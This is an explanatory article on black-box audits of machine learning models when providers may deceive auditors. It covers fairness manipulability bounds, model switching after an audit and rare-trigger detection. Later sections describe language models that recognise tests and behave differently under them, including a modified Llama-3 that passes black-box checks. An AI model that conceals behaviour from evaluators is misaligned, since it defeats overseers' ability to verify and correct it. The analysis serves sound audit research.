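# Black-box audits of machine learning models when the provider may deceive the auditor

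## The parties, the queries and the possible deceptions

In a black-box audit, an independent party tests a machine learning model by sending it inputs and seeing only its answers. A machine learning model is a program that learns its decision rule from data instead of following one written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and online platforms use them to remove posts. The organisation that runs a model usually keeps the code, parameters and training data private, so an outsider who wants to know how the model treats people mostly has to query it from outside. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act among the rules that increasingly require external assessments.

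The organisation under audit, however, supplies the evidence. It can often tell which questions come from the auditor, and nothing in the exchange forces it to answer them as it would answer a customer's. Researchers have studied this problem mostly for fairness audits of classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". Most of the exact results are also about classifiers. Far fewer claims have been proved for language models, which return free text.

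### The provider, the user and the auditor

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The assessors must work separately from the engineers who built the system, though one company may employ both. The target must be a concrete system, ideally one in real use, so an experiment on a hypothetical model that the researchers trained themselves does not count. The expectations can range from a loose list of principles to a numerical limit. The auditors must also intend the result to inform a judgement with consequences, such as a fine, a ban or a redesign.

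Such an audit involves three parties. Godinot's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, describes what each one wants and sees. The provider is the organisation that hosts the model and answers the queries. It may have built the model or may only be one link in a longer supply chain, but the thesis assumes it has full access to the code, parameters and training data. The provider earns more when customers believe the model's predictions are accurate.

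Users are the people affected by the model's predictions, including those who never send a query, such as a borrower whose details a bank clerk types in. A user sees her own answer and very few others, so a single refused applicant cannot tell whether the model treats her group worse than another. The auditor, which may be a regulator, an auditing firm, a journalist, a researcher or a group of users, wants to find out whether it does. The easiest method would be to collect the answers that users received, but privacy and cost usually rule this out, so the auditor queries the model instead. It then sees only the answers to its own queries, although it needs to know what the model tells users.

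Birhane and colleagues distinguish auditors who have a contract with the audited company from those who don't. The company often selects and pays the auditors it contracts with. Auditors without a contract are freer to choose what to audit, but they typically struggle to get the information they need.

Godinot gives three incentives for a provider to cheat. A good audit result helps its reputation, a bad one may bring a fine, and some requirements conflict. For example, a lender may find that the most accurate model it can train treats groups less equally than the rules allow. It could show the auditor a model that meets the rules and keep serving the more accurate one, instead of settling on a compromise. It will often know when to do so, because regulators currently have to announce an audit in advance (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*).

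### What queries can measure

Query access means that the auditor can choose any input and see the model's output. The audit set is the inputs whose outputs the auditor uses to reach a verdict. If the provider answers truthfully, an auditor with query access and an audit set can estimate any property that depends only on how the final model maps inputs to outputs.

Error rates are one such property. A lending model's false positive rate, for example, is the share approved among applicants who would not have repaid. To compute it, the auditor needs the true outcomes as well as the model's answers, but nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Robustness is another such property. To test it, the auditor submits an application, resubmits it with a small change, and checks whether the answer flips. The result applies only to the inputs the auditor tried.

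Differences between groups are the property that most of the theory studies, and the usual measure is the parity gap (the literature calls it the demographic parity difference):

parity gap = P(favourable answer | group A) − P(favourable answer | group B)

The auditor estimates the parity gap by subtracting one group's rate of favourable answers in the audit set from the other's. This doesn't require true outcomes, so the gap is easy to measure. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, that also makes it the easiest fairness measure to fake, since the provider only has to give each group the right proportion of favourable answers, no matter which members receive them. Stricter measures include comparing error rates between groups.

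An auditor who can only query a model generally cannot establish how it was trained. Godinot gives the example of privacy, where checking whether the training procedure protected the people in the training data requires access to the training pipeline. Two procedures can produce models that give identical answers to every possible input, even though only one procedure protected those people. Answers can still provide some evidence. If a model reproduces a private record word for word, the record was very probably in its training data. But the record may have been there even if the model never reproduces it in a thousand queries.

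*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the most capable general-purpose models, ranks audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors typically work for a few weeks through the model's programming interface, with limited internal information. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but not undisclosed training runs or "any intentional concealment", and they largely accept what the company tells them without checking it.

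### A lender and 400 test applications

Suppose a lender runs a model that approves or refuses loans, and a regulator sends it 400 test applications, 200 from group A and 200 from group B. The model approves 120 from group A and 100 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 50%, so the estimated parity gap is 0.10.

Whether that is a violation depends on the requirement. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" for hiring, the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. Here it is 83%, so the lender would pass if the rule applied to lending. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) regard a small parity gap as a stronger requirement than the four-fifths rule. If the regulator limits the gap to 0.05 in either direction, the lender fails.

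But it fails on a sample, and the gap varies from sample to sample. If the test applications are random draws from the two groups, the standard error of the gap is √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 0.05, so the 95% margin is about 0.10. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.20, even if the lender answered every query honestly. More queries narrow this range slowly. According to Yan and Zhang, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. Cutting the lender's margin from 0.10 to 0.05 takes about 1,500 applications, and cutting it to 0.01 takes about 38,000.

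An audit method is sound if, under its stated assumptions, a provider that breaks the requirement has only a small, known probability of passing. With 400 random applications and truthful answers, the regulator's method would measure a gap below the 0.05 limit about once in a thousand audits if the lender's true gap were 0.20, and about once in six if it were 0.10. The method is therefore sound against large violations but rather weak against moderate ones. A bigger audit set would fix this.

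All of those probabilities assume that the lender tells the truth. Each answer that differs from the model's real one can move the measured gap by 1/200, or 0.005, so ten such answers out of 400 are enough to turn a gap of 0.10 into one of 0.05. Godinot and colleagues prove that, in general, the provider must change at least (gap − limit) × n answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. Hiding an excess of 0.01 in a balanced set of 400 therefore takes two changed answers. An unbalanced audit set makes deception easier, because with only 50 applications from group B, a single changed answer there moves the gap by 0.02.

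A larger audit set reduces sampling error, but it does not reduce the share of answers the lender would have to falsify. With 40,000 applications the lender would need to change 1,000 answers instead of ten, which is still 2.5% of the total.

### Three deceptions and the inference that each one breaks

Drawing a conclusion about the lender's actual customers from 400 answers requires assumptions. Le Merrer (2024), in the lecture slides *Algorithmic audits of AIs*, lists those of the standard theory: the auditor knows what the population of inputs looks like, both groups are of reasonable size, the auditor knows what type of model it faces, and the model stays the same between queries. A more basic assumption is that the provider is truthful. A provider can undermine the reasoning in three places.

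The provider can answer the auditor differently from its users. Godinot calls an audit manipulated if the auditor's view of the model differs from the user's view on even one input. The auditor then can't reliably infer what answers applicants get from the answers it receives. It may record a gap of 0.05 between two groups' approval rates at a lender while real applicants in those groups are approved at rates of 60% and 50%, a gap of 0.10. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore split the audit into two tests, one of whether the answers meet the fairness requirement and one of whether they are the model's real answers. An auditor who runs only the fairness test learns very little from a pass. Researchers have found such mismatches in data from Meta and TikTok, but could not always tell whether they were intentional. An accidental mismatch, such as one caused by a faulty research interface,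 misleads the auditor as much as a deliberate one.

The provider can also answer every query truthfully and change the model after the audit. The regulator's 400 answers were then correct on the day, but the regulator would be wrong to infer that the model in service later behaves the same way. Yan and Zhang assume that the new model must still agree with the old one on every input the auditor tried. This is sensible because the auditor could send those inputs again, but the provider can still change the answers to all other inputs. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, give an example with twelve people, six in each group. The audited model gives favourable answers to four people in one group and two in the other, a gap of one third. A replacement model agrees with it on every audited person but gives favourable answers to five and one, a gap of two thirds. In their analysis,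 a larger audit set limits such changes but does not rule them out.

Random sampling does not protect against a provider that switches models after answering the auditor's queries, because it justifies conclusions about untested applicants only for the model that produced the answers. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof when its estimate stays within a set error for every model that the provider could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers. This standard is much harder to meet than accuracy for the original model alone.

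Finally, the provider can leave both the model and its answers alone but give false or misleading information about them, which undermines whatever the auditor infers from that information. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines a company that holds the full dataset and discloses only a part chosen to make its model look fair. If the lender had supplied the 400 applications itself, every answer could be genuine and the gap of 0.10 would still be an unreliable estimate of the gap among its customers. The provider can also give false explanations for its decisions. Le Merrer compares it to a bouncer who turns away a guest because of age and gives the guest's costume as the reason. The provider can also misstate the type of model it uses. Yan and Zhang's guarantee covers every model in the class that the auditor believes the company uses, but it doesn't apply if the company's model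 is outside that class.

A defence against one of these deceptions may not prevent the others. For example, proof that the lender's model has not changed since March does not show that the regulator's test applications resembled real ones. Most of this work assumes that the auditor is honest, but *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that acts through a colluding auditor.

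### A model that behaves differently under test

An audit of a language model can also go wrong without any dishonesty by the provider. Test prompts can differ from ordinary ones in ways that the model detects, and its outputs may change as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring how well models can tell the two apart, warns that a model may behave better because the prompt looks like a test, or worse because the actions in it look simulated and so without consequences.

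By Godinot's definition this is not a manipulated audit, because the provider runs one model for everybody. An auditor who typed in a user's exact prompt would get the same answers as the user. But the auditor's prompts are unlike users' prompts, so the estimate is wrong even though the provider was honest. This is less of a concern for the lender's classifier, which receives one application in a fixed format and little else that could affect its output.

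It is less clear how often this happens. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that frontier models recognise tests more often than chance would predict, but a model can recognise a test without acting on it. A 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues compared how often models comply with requests when they appear to be under observation and when they do not. The difference exceeded one percent in only five of 25 models. This is somewhat reassuring, although more advanced models have been released since.

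The two problems can overlap. Le Merrer cites the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a precedent for deceptive providers, but in that case the inspector and the driver had the same car with the same software, which the manufacturer had written to recognise an emissions test. A company that trained a language model to do the equivalent would be deceiving its auditor even if it served everyone the same model, because the company arranged the difference in behaviour. An auditor can therefore use proof of identical models to detect a provider that swaps one model for another, but not to detect a test-sensitive model. Test inputs that look like ordinary use help against both.

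## What answers on tested inputs show about untested inputs

If the lender answered all 400 test applications truthfully, the regulator knows 400 of the model's decisions. But it wants to know about the applicants it did not test, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time they apply. False answers during the audit are a separate problem, which an auditor with its own labelled data can partly address.

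The new model must still give the same answers in the 400 audited cases, and Yan and Zhang also assume that it comes from the same model class as the old one. The audit's value then depends on how differently such models can treat people whose cases were not audited.

### Consistent models and manipulability

Let H be the model class, the set of all models the provider could have deployed. Let h be the model that answered the auditor, and S the audit set. A model in H is consistent if it gives the same answer as h on every input in S. Many models may be consistent, and the auditor cannot tell from the answers which of them is deployed.

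Manipulability measures how much this matters:

manipulability = largest parity gap of any consistent model − smallest parity gap of any consistent model

A parity gap lies between −1 and 1, so manipulability lies between 0 and 2. If manipulability is 0.04, an auditor who reports the midpoint of the range is wrong by at most 0.02, no matter which consistent model the provider deploys. If it is 1.6, the provider could heavily favour one group without contradicting any of its answers.

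The same answers can leave very different amounts of manipulability, depending on the model class. Suppose the lender's model looks only at a credit score from 1 to 1,000 and approves everyone at or above some cut-off. The regulator asks about a score of 500, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, halving the remaining range each time. After ten queries it knows the exact cut-off. No other model in the class agrees with all ten answers, so manipulability is zero. If the lender may instead use any rule, the same ten answers establish the decisions for only those ten scores, and the model could approve or reject applicants with any of the other 990.

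The auditor therefore needs to know the class. In the setting Godinot describes, the provider declares the class before the audit. The auditor also knows which group each person in the population belongs to, and the provider knows that the auditor will measure the parity gap. The provider may study the auditor's queries and choose its next model based on them.

### Choosing queries that narrow the range

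Yan and Zhang's best method plans the audit as a game. The auditor picks an input, and an imaginary opponent picks the answer that leaves the auditor with the most work, as long as some model in the class fits all the answers so far. Let V be the set of models that are still consistent and ε the error the auditor will accept. The number of further queries the auditor needs against this opponent is:

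Cost(V) = 0, if the manipulability of V is at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over inputs x of [max over answers y of Cost(the models in V that answer y on x)], otherwise

The auditor always sends the input that minimizes the number of queries still needed in the worst case. It stops when manipulability is at most 2ε and reports the midpoint of the range of gaps among consistent models, which is within ε of every gap in that range. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer queries in the worst case.

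Yan and Zhang show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, even an algorithm with time to go through the models one by one cannot compute a rough approximation of Cost. For most classes, going through the models one by one would already take far too long.

They therefore offer a second method, which only requires the auditor to be able to train models of the declared class. A learning algorithm produces a guess at the provider's model. The auditor then looks for two models in the class that agree with the guess on a trial set of inputs but have parity gaps more than 2ε apart. Each time it finds such a pair, it adds inputs on which at least one of the two differs from the guess. When it can find no more pairs, it sends the trial set to the provider. If every answer matches the guess, the audit ends, because all models in the class that fit the answers have parity gaps within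 2ε of each other. If an answer differs, the learning algorithm corrects its guess and the auditor starts another round.

The table compares query counts, leaving out constant factors. K is the number of models in the class, and n is the number of possible inputs. M is the largest number of wrong guesses the learning algorithm can make, which is log₂ K for a simple algorithm, and δ is the probability that the method fails. The disagreement coefficient θ is large when models that are almost the same overall disagree on many different inputs.

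| Method | Queries for a manipulation-proof estimate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | (1/ε²) × ln K | Many queries when ε is small |
| Learning the provider's model | θ × ln K × ln(1/ε) | θ can be large |
| Optimal method without random choices | Cost(H) | Nobody can compute Cost(H) efficiently |
| Repeated guessing | Cost(H) × M × log(KM/δ) × log n | The auditor must train many models |

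For simple model classes, an auditor can need far fewer queries than random sampling requires. Under favourable conditions, it can learn a basic linear model with d features in about d × ln(1/ε) queries. With ten features and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 queries, before constant factors. A random sample needs about 1/ε², or 10,000, just to estimate the current model's gap. Once the auditor has nearly learned the model, the provider can change it very little without contradicting earlier answers, because all models consistent with those answers are nearly the same.

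But guarding against a later switch can also take far more queries than estimating the gap in approval rates. Yan and Zhang give an example in which one group contains a single person, whom every model refuses, and the other contains n people, whom a model may approve or refuse in any combination. A fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate the gap within 0.25, however large n is. But if the provider refuses everybody during the audit and the auditor tests half of the n people, the provider can later approve the other half and change the gap by 0.5. To prevent this, the auditor needs a number of queries proportional to n.

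Yan and Zhang also tested repeated guessing on logistic regression, a simple linear model, using two small datasets and between 20 and 120 queries. It left less manipulability than random sampling at every number of queries they tried. They did not test it on more flexible models, where the auditor would have to train many copies that each take a lot of compute.

### A class that can fit any labelling

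The entries in the table grow with K, and for flexible classes K is enormous. If the lender can approve and refuse 2,000 people in any pattern, its class contains 2²⁰⁰⁰ models and ln K is about 1,386. With ε = 0.05, the entry for random sampling is more than 550,000 queries, which is useless when there are only 2,000 people to ask about. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that choosing the queries better would not help in this case.

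The theorem assumes a finite population in which everyone counts equally. Its strongest assumption is that, for each possible pattern of approvals and refusals, the model class contains a model that produces it. The auditor therefore cannot use one person's answer to infer anything about anyone else's. The theorem also makes the familiar assumption that the deployed model repeats the audited answers.

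The proof splits each group into tested and untested people. The tested people contribute a fixed amount to the parity gap, since their answers cannot change. Among the untested, the provider gets the largest gap by approving everyone in group A and refusing everyone in group B, and the smallest by doing the reverse. Both models are in the class, because every pattern is. If the auditor tested a share a of group A and a share b of group B, this gives:

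manipulability = (1 − a) + (1 − b)

Suppose the lender's population has 1,000 people in each group and the regulator tests 200 from each. Manipulability is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If the model approves 120 of the people tested in group A and 100 of those tested in group B, the lender can keep those decisions and later deploy a model with an approval gap of 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 in favour of A, or 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 in favour of B.

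The formula includes neither which people were tested nor the model's answers about them. For a given number of people from each group, no query strategy therefore achieves lower manipulability than random sampling. An auditor who chooses 200 especially informative applicants from each group, adapting each query to the previous answers, ends up with exactly the same manipulability as one who draws them at random.

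"Random sampling" in the theorem means random draws within each group, and the auditor still chooses how many people to test in each. If group A has 1,800 members and group B has 200, then 200 queries split proportionally leave manipulability at 1.8, while 200 queries all on group B lower it to 1. But the auditor would then know nothing about group A and could not estimate the gap.

The theorem also applies when the auditor doesn't know the class, because the auditor must then allow for every pattern of answers, which is the same as assuming a class that can produce them all. The auditor therefore needs to know the class to beat random sampling, though knowing it isn't sufficient.

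Few real models can fit every labelling of a whole population, so Godinot and colleagues tried to extend the result to models that can fit any audit set of limited size and remain accurate elsewhere, as some large models do. Their lower bound for this case is weak because it is zero or negative whenever the auditor tests the same share of each group, and manipulability is never negative. Their premises support a stronger bound when the groups are the same size. If the model class can fit the audited answers and favour either group on the untested inputs with error rate e, manipulability is at least 2(1 − s)(1 − 2e), where s is the share tested. For s = 0.2 and e = 0.05, the bound is 1.44, not far below the 1.6 for a class that can fit every labelling.

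### Memory and capacity

To see what happens between the credit-score cut-off and the unlimited class, Godinot and colleagues worked out a toy model with an adjustable memory. A "dictionary" stores the answers for m inputs and refuses everybody else. Every approval takes up one entry. Let r be the number of entries left after the model has stored the approvals that the auditor saw. Then:

manipulability = min(untested people in A, r) / size of A + min(untested people in B, r) / size of B

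The lender approves 600 people in group A and 500 in group B. Suppose its dictionary has exactly the 1,100 entries this requires. The regulator's random sample contains 220 approvals, which leaves r = 880. Only 800 people in each group are untested, so the memory limit has no effect and manipulability is 1.6, the same as for the unlimited class. A regulator who somehow picked 400 approved applicants, 200 from each group, would leave r = 700 and reduce manipulability to 1.4. Choosing queries well can therefore reduce manipulability when memory is limited, though not by much here.

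Godinot and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 inputs, 30% of them in one group. When the memory was 500, even the best audit set of 300 inputs barely brought manipulability down to 1. When the memory was above 700 and audit sets contained 100 inputs, they found no difference between the best set and a random one.

Real models don't have a memory setting, so the experiments need another measure of capacity. Godinot and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. The experimenter labels m inputs by tossing a coin for each, then finds the model in the class that fits these labels best. With labels σᵢ and model answers h(xᵢ) both written as +1 or −1, the measure is:

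Rademacher complexity = average over coin tosses of [max over h in H of (1/m) × Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)]

A class scores 1 if it can fit any labelling, 0.2 if it matches 60% of the random labels, and 0 if it does no better than chance. If the class can fit random labels on the untested people, it can also fit the pattern "approve group A, refuse group B" on most of them, which is enough for the provider to discriminate against group B.

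A model class's capacity also limits audits of honest providers. Yan and Zhang measure capacity by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. When that size is much larger than 1/ε², there are populations for which any method needs on the order of 1/ε² queries just to estimate the current gap to within ε, about as many as random sampling needs.

### Experiments on three datasets

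Godinot and colleagues measured both quantities on three datasets common in fairness research. StudentPerf has 395 students, and the model predicts who will pass an exam. COMPAS has 6,172 people from the US criminal justice system, and the model predicts who will reoffend. AdultIncome has 22,268 people, and the model predicts who earns at least $50,000.

The experiments used linear models, perceptrons (another simple type), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They covered 500 settings across these four families, such as the maximum depth of a tree, with each setting treated as a separate class. The auditor tested a random 10% of the dataset, and the results are averages over 15 such audit sets.

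To measure manipulability, they searched the models consistent with the audited answers for those with the largest and smallest gaps between groups. They did this by training models with a reward for favouring one group and a heavy penalty for contradicting an audited answer. Training does not always find the most extreme model, so the provider may have had somewhat more room to manipulate the gap than they measured.

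On all three datasets, manipulability rose with capacity. On COMPAS and AdultIncome, linear models and perceptrons had very low manipulability at every setting. On StudentPerf, even these simple models could fit much of the data, and they were harder to audit. The tree-based models reached the maximum capacity of 1 on AdultIncome and StudentPerf, where their manipulability rose to almost 2. The theorem gives 1.8 when the auditor tests a tenth of each group. On COMPAS, no model class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was much smaller.

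The settings that predicted best on new data mostly had low capacity, and for COMPAS and AdultIncome their manipulability was close to zero. A provider that only wants an accurate model will therefore often end up with one that is easy to audit, but a dishonest provider can look for a different setting.

To measure how much accuracy a provider would lose by choosing the most manipulable class in each family, Godinot and colleagues compared the test accuracy of the best model in that class with that of the best model in the most accurate class. The difference was below 1% in ten of the twelve combinations of family and dataset. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on StudentPerf.

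The result is more worrying for boosted trees than for linear models. The linear classes all had similar, low capacities on the two larger datasets, so a provider that switched to the most manipulable one would lose little accuracy but also gain little room to manipulate. Boosted trees covered almost the whole range of capacities on AdultIncome and StudentPerf, and the loss of accuracy was still below 1%.

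The comparison also concerns the best model in each class, which the provider could show the auditor. The provider might then deploy the model with the extreme parity gap, which is a different member of the class and could be much less accurate. The experiment therefore shows that a provider can make room for manipulation with little loss of accuracy, but not that accuracy would stay high if the provider used all of that room.

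### How far the gap can grow after the audit

Manipulability gives the whole range of possible gaps. A regulator may care more about how much worse the gap can get than it was during the audit. Verma and colleagues derived a lower bound for this, again for a provider whose models can fit any labelling:

increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s_max, or zero if B is larger than N

B is the number of inputs the auditor can test, and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose answers the provider could flip to widen the gap, which includes everyone in the favoured group whom the audited model refuses, plus everyone in the other group whom it approves.

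In the lender's population, the model approves 60% of the 1,000 people in group A and 50% of the 1,000 in group B. It therefore refuses 400 people in A and approves 500 in B, so N = 900. With B = 400, the increase is at least (900 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.5. The lender can pass the audit with a gap in approval rates of 0.10 and then deploy a model with a gap of 0.60.

The proof is mostly counting. When the groups are equally large, each flipped answer adds 1/1,000 to the gap, and the lender can't flip audited answers. The auditor does best to use each query on a different one of the 900 people whose answers could be flipped to widen the gap, which leaves 500 that the lender can still flip. The bound is exact for groups of equal size.

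No real auditor could choose its queries that well, because it would have to know whom the model refuses before asking. A random audit of 200 people per group would reach about 80 of the 400 refused people in A and 100 of the 500 approved people in B. The provider could then flip the other 720 answers and widen the gap by 0.72 to 0.82, which matches the figure from Godinot and colleagues' theorem. So for the usual kind of audit, 0.5 understates what an unrestricted provider could do.

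An auditor that concentrates on the 900 people who matter also gets a distorted picture of the current model, since it sees only refusals in A and only approvals in B. Verma and colleagues therefore calculate a second bound for auditors whose sample must also measure the gap to within a tolerance α. If the groups are equally large and the auditor tests equal numbers from each, the bound becomes (N − (B/2)(1 + t)) / s_max, where t is the true gap plus α. With α = 0.05, the lender's gap can grow by 0.67. The tolerance covers only the size of the gap, so a sample in which group B appears to be favoured would still qualify. If the sample must also get the direction right, the gap can grow by 0.71.

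The first bound can be far too low when the groups differ in size. Suppose the same approval rates apply to 1,800 people in A and 200 in B, and the auditor has 50 queries. Then N is 720 + 100 = 820 and the bound is 0.43. But each flipped answer in B moves the gap by 1/200, and the auditor can protect only 50 of the 100 approved people in B. Flipping the answers for the other 50 adds 0.25 to the gap, and flipping those for the 720 people in A adds 0.40, so the gap can grow by 0.65.

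### Which premises make the bound pessimistic

The bound of 0.5 is much too pessimistic for simple models, because it assumes that the lender's models can produce any pattern of answers. Verma and colleagues trained logistic regression and a small neural network to widen the gap as far as possible while agreeing with the audit set, and the increases always stayed below the theoretical bound. For logistic regression on COMPAS, about 50 audited inputs were enough to make the increase very small, though auditing that many barely lowers the theoretical bound because 50 is a tiny part of the dataset.

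A regulator can rely on this only if the provider has to keep to the declared class. Otherwise, the lender could easily store the 400 audited applications with their answers, return the stored answer when one is resubmitted, and use a new, more biased model for everyone else. The combined system would match every audited answer, however simple the new model is. It would no longer be a logistic regression, but the regulator could not discover that by resending its 400 applications. The assumption of unlimited capacity is therefore quite realistic for a provider that is free to write its own software, though pessimistic for one that is held to a simple class. Large neural networks may not need stored answers, because they can memorise arbitrary labels, but neither paper includes a test on a language model.

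The bound also ignores accuracy. To widen its gap by 0.5, the lender would have to reverse 500 decisions, a quarter of the total, without regard to who repays. A result from Yan and Zhang shows how much the gap can change if the lender keeps its model accurate. If two models disagree on a share α of the population, their parity gaps differ by at most α/p, where p is the smaller group's share of the population. Two models that are each correct on 90% of applicants can disagree on at most 20% of them, so with groups of equal size the gap can change by at most 0.4. If both models are 99% accurate, the limit is 0.04.

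Accuracy protects applicants well only when the outcome is easy to predict, and loan repayment is hard to predict. It also protects small groups less. If group B makes up 10% of the population, a provider can change the gap by 0.4 by reversing only 4% of all decisions, all in group B.

The finite population, by contrast, makes the auditor's position look better than it usually is, because testing 400 people out of 2,000 covers a fifth of the population. With a million people in each group and the same approval rates, N is 900,000 and the bound is 0.8996, while the gap could grow by at most 0.9. Godinot notes that an auditor facing an infinite population can test a finite random sample and extend the results by standard statistical arguments. But those arguments rely on the class having limited capacity, so they help little when its capacity is high, which is when the auditor most needs them.

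The last premise is that the provider wants the largest gap it can get, which is true of few companies. A lender wants profit, and a larger gap is more likely to be a side effect of a more profitable model than a goal. Godinot regards the worst case as unlikely in practice because a provider would have to weigh manipulation against accuracy. The figure of 0.5 is therefore a poor forecast of what a typical lender will do, but a regulator that wants a guarantee still has to allow for it.

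A lender can break the rules without coming near the worst case. Suppose the regulator's limit is 0.05 and the audited model is exactly at the limit. The lender can double the gap to 0.10 by reversing 50 of the 1,600 decisions that the regulator did not test (about 3%), provided each reversal widens the gap. A routine update to the model could easily change that many.

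## Detecting behaviour that appears only under rare conditions

The parity gap is an average, so a model can have a small gap and still treat a few people very badly. Suppose the lender's model refuses every applicant from one small postcode, however good the application is. If one applicant in 10,000 lives there, these refusals change the overall approval rate by at most 0.0001, which is far too little to detect in an estimate from 400 applications.

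A language model's rare failures can matter more than its average behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that gives dangerous instructions in reply to one query in 10,000 would do so 100,000 times per billion queries.

### How many random queries an auditor needs

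Call the condition that sets off the behaviour the trigger, and let e be the trigger rate, the probability that a random audit query meets this condition. Each query misses the trigger with probability 1 − e. If the auditor draws m queries independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − e)^m, so:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − e)^m

If one query in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, an auditor who sends 1,000 queries has about a 9.5% chance of observing it. With 10,000 queries, the auditor can expect one hit on average, but the chance of getting at least one is only 63%. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 queries. For any small trigger rate e, the auditor needs about 3/e queries for a 95% chance and 4.6/e for a 99% chance.

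By the same formula, if the regulator finds nothing wrong in 400 random applications, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that affect more than about 0.75% of applicants. If the lender has 100,000 customers, a trigger could still affect about 750 of them.

The auditor also has to recognise the misbehaviour. If the model refuses a single applicant from the trigger postcode, that looks like any other refusal unless the auditor knows that the application was strong. If the model misbehaves on only a fifth of trigger inputs, the auditor needs five times as many queries.

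### Triggers that are rarer in the audit than in use

Even when nobody is dishonest, users may encounter the trigger far more often than the auditor does. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026, preprint) studies how much an auditor can learn when this happens. One of its examples is a self-driving car that the maker tests on data with very little snow and that someone then drives every day in a snowy region.

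In Srivastava's theory, the model contains a hidden switch, which is on when the input meets the trigger and off otherwise. The auditor sees the outputs but not the switch. As before, e is the trigger rate among audit queries. Let d be the trigger rate in real use, ℓ₁ the average harm on trigger inputs and ℓ₀ the average harm on all others, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor wants to estimate:

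harm in use = d × ℓ₁ + (1 − d) × ℓ₀

Now compare this model with a safe one that has no switch and gives the same outputs on all non-trigger inputs. Their harm in use differs by d × L, where L is the difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀. With probability (1 − e)^m, none of the auditor's m random queries hits the trigger. The answers are then the same for both models, so the auditor must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate cannot be close to both true values. For at least one of the two models, Srivastava proves:

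average error ≥ (dL / 4) × (1 − e)^m

The argument supports dL/2 rather than dL/4, because the errors for the two models add up to at least dL whenever the answers are the same.

Suppose trigger inputs make up one in 10,000 audit queries but one in ten inputs in use. The unsafe model causes harm on every trigger input and on no others, while the safe model never causes harm. Their harm rates in use are therefore 10% and zero. After 1,000 queries, the auditor's estimate is off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models. After 30,000 queries, this lower bound on the error falls to about 0.12 points.

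The result depends on the auditor having no inputs from real use. If the auditor could sample user inputs at random, 29 of them would give a 95% chance of including one with a trigger that appears in a tenth of all user inputs. The proof also requires the two models to match exactly on every non-trigger input. Srivastava notes that these are worst-case models, and that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such trigger behaviour.

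### A trigger rate of zero

A provider may recognise the auditor's queries by the account they come from, the dates of the audit or the usual form of the test applications, and turn the misbehaviour off for them. The trigger is then "this query does not come from the auditor". Nearly all users' queries meet that condition and no audit query does, so d is close to 1 and the trigger rate in the audit, e, is exactly 0.

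With e = 0, the probability of detection is zero for every m, and the lower bound on the error stays at dL/4. An auditor who gets 30,000 clean answers learns nothing from them about how the model behaves with users. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that as long as a language model can recognise test conditions, more sampling under those conditions cannot settle how it behaves elsewhere. The paper shows that this can happen in practice with a modified version of Llama-3, an openly available model, that standard black-box tests could not distinguish from a well-behaved one.

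A language model that recognises tests can cause the same problem without help from the provider's software. In *EvalDetectBench*, 12 models distinguished test transcripts from real ones with scores between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes newer models as better at recognising artificial environments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its Mythos 5.2 model.

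The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how often the behaviour appears during testing, whatever makes it rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 queries that it does not recognise as tests, and it recognises 80% of test queries. The auditor will then see the behaviour about once in 5,000 queries, and will need about 15,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 3,000 if the model recognised no tests. If the model recognises every test query, the auditor will not see the behaviour with any number of queries.

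A safety test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was supposed to measure did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

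OpenAI could discover this because it had records of real use, which an outside auditor usually lacks. Without them, the auditor does not know whether to adjust a test result up or down. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

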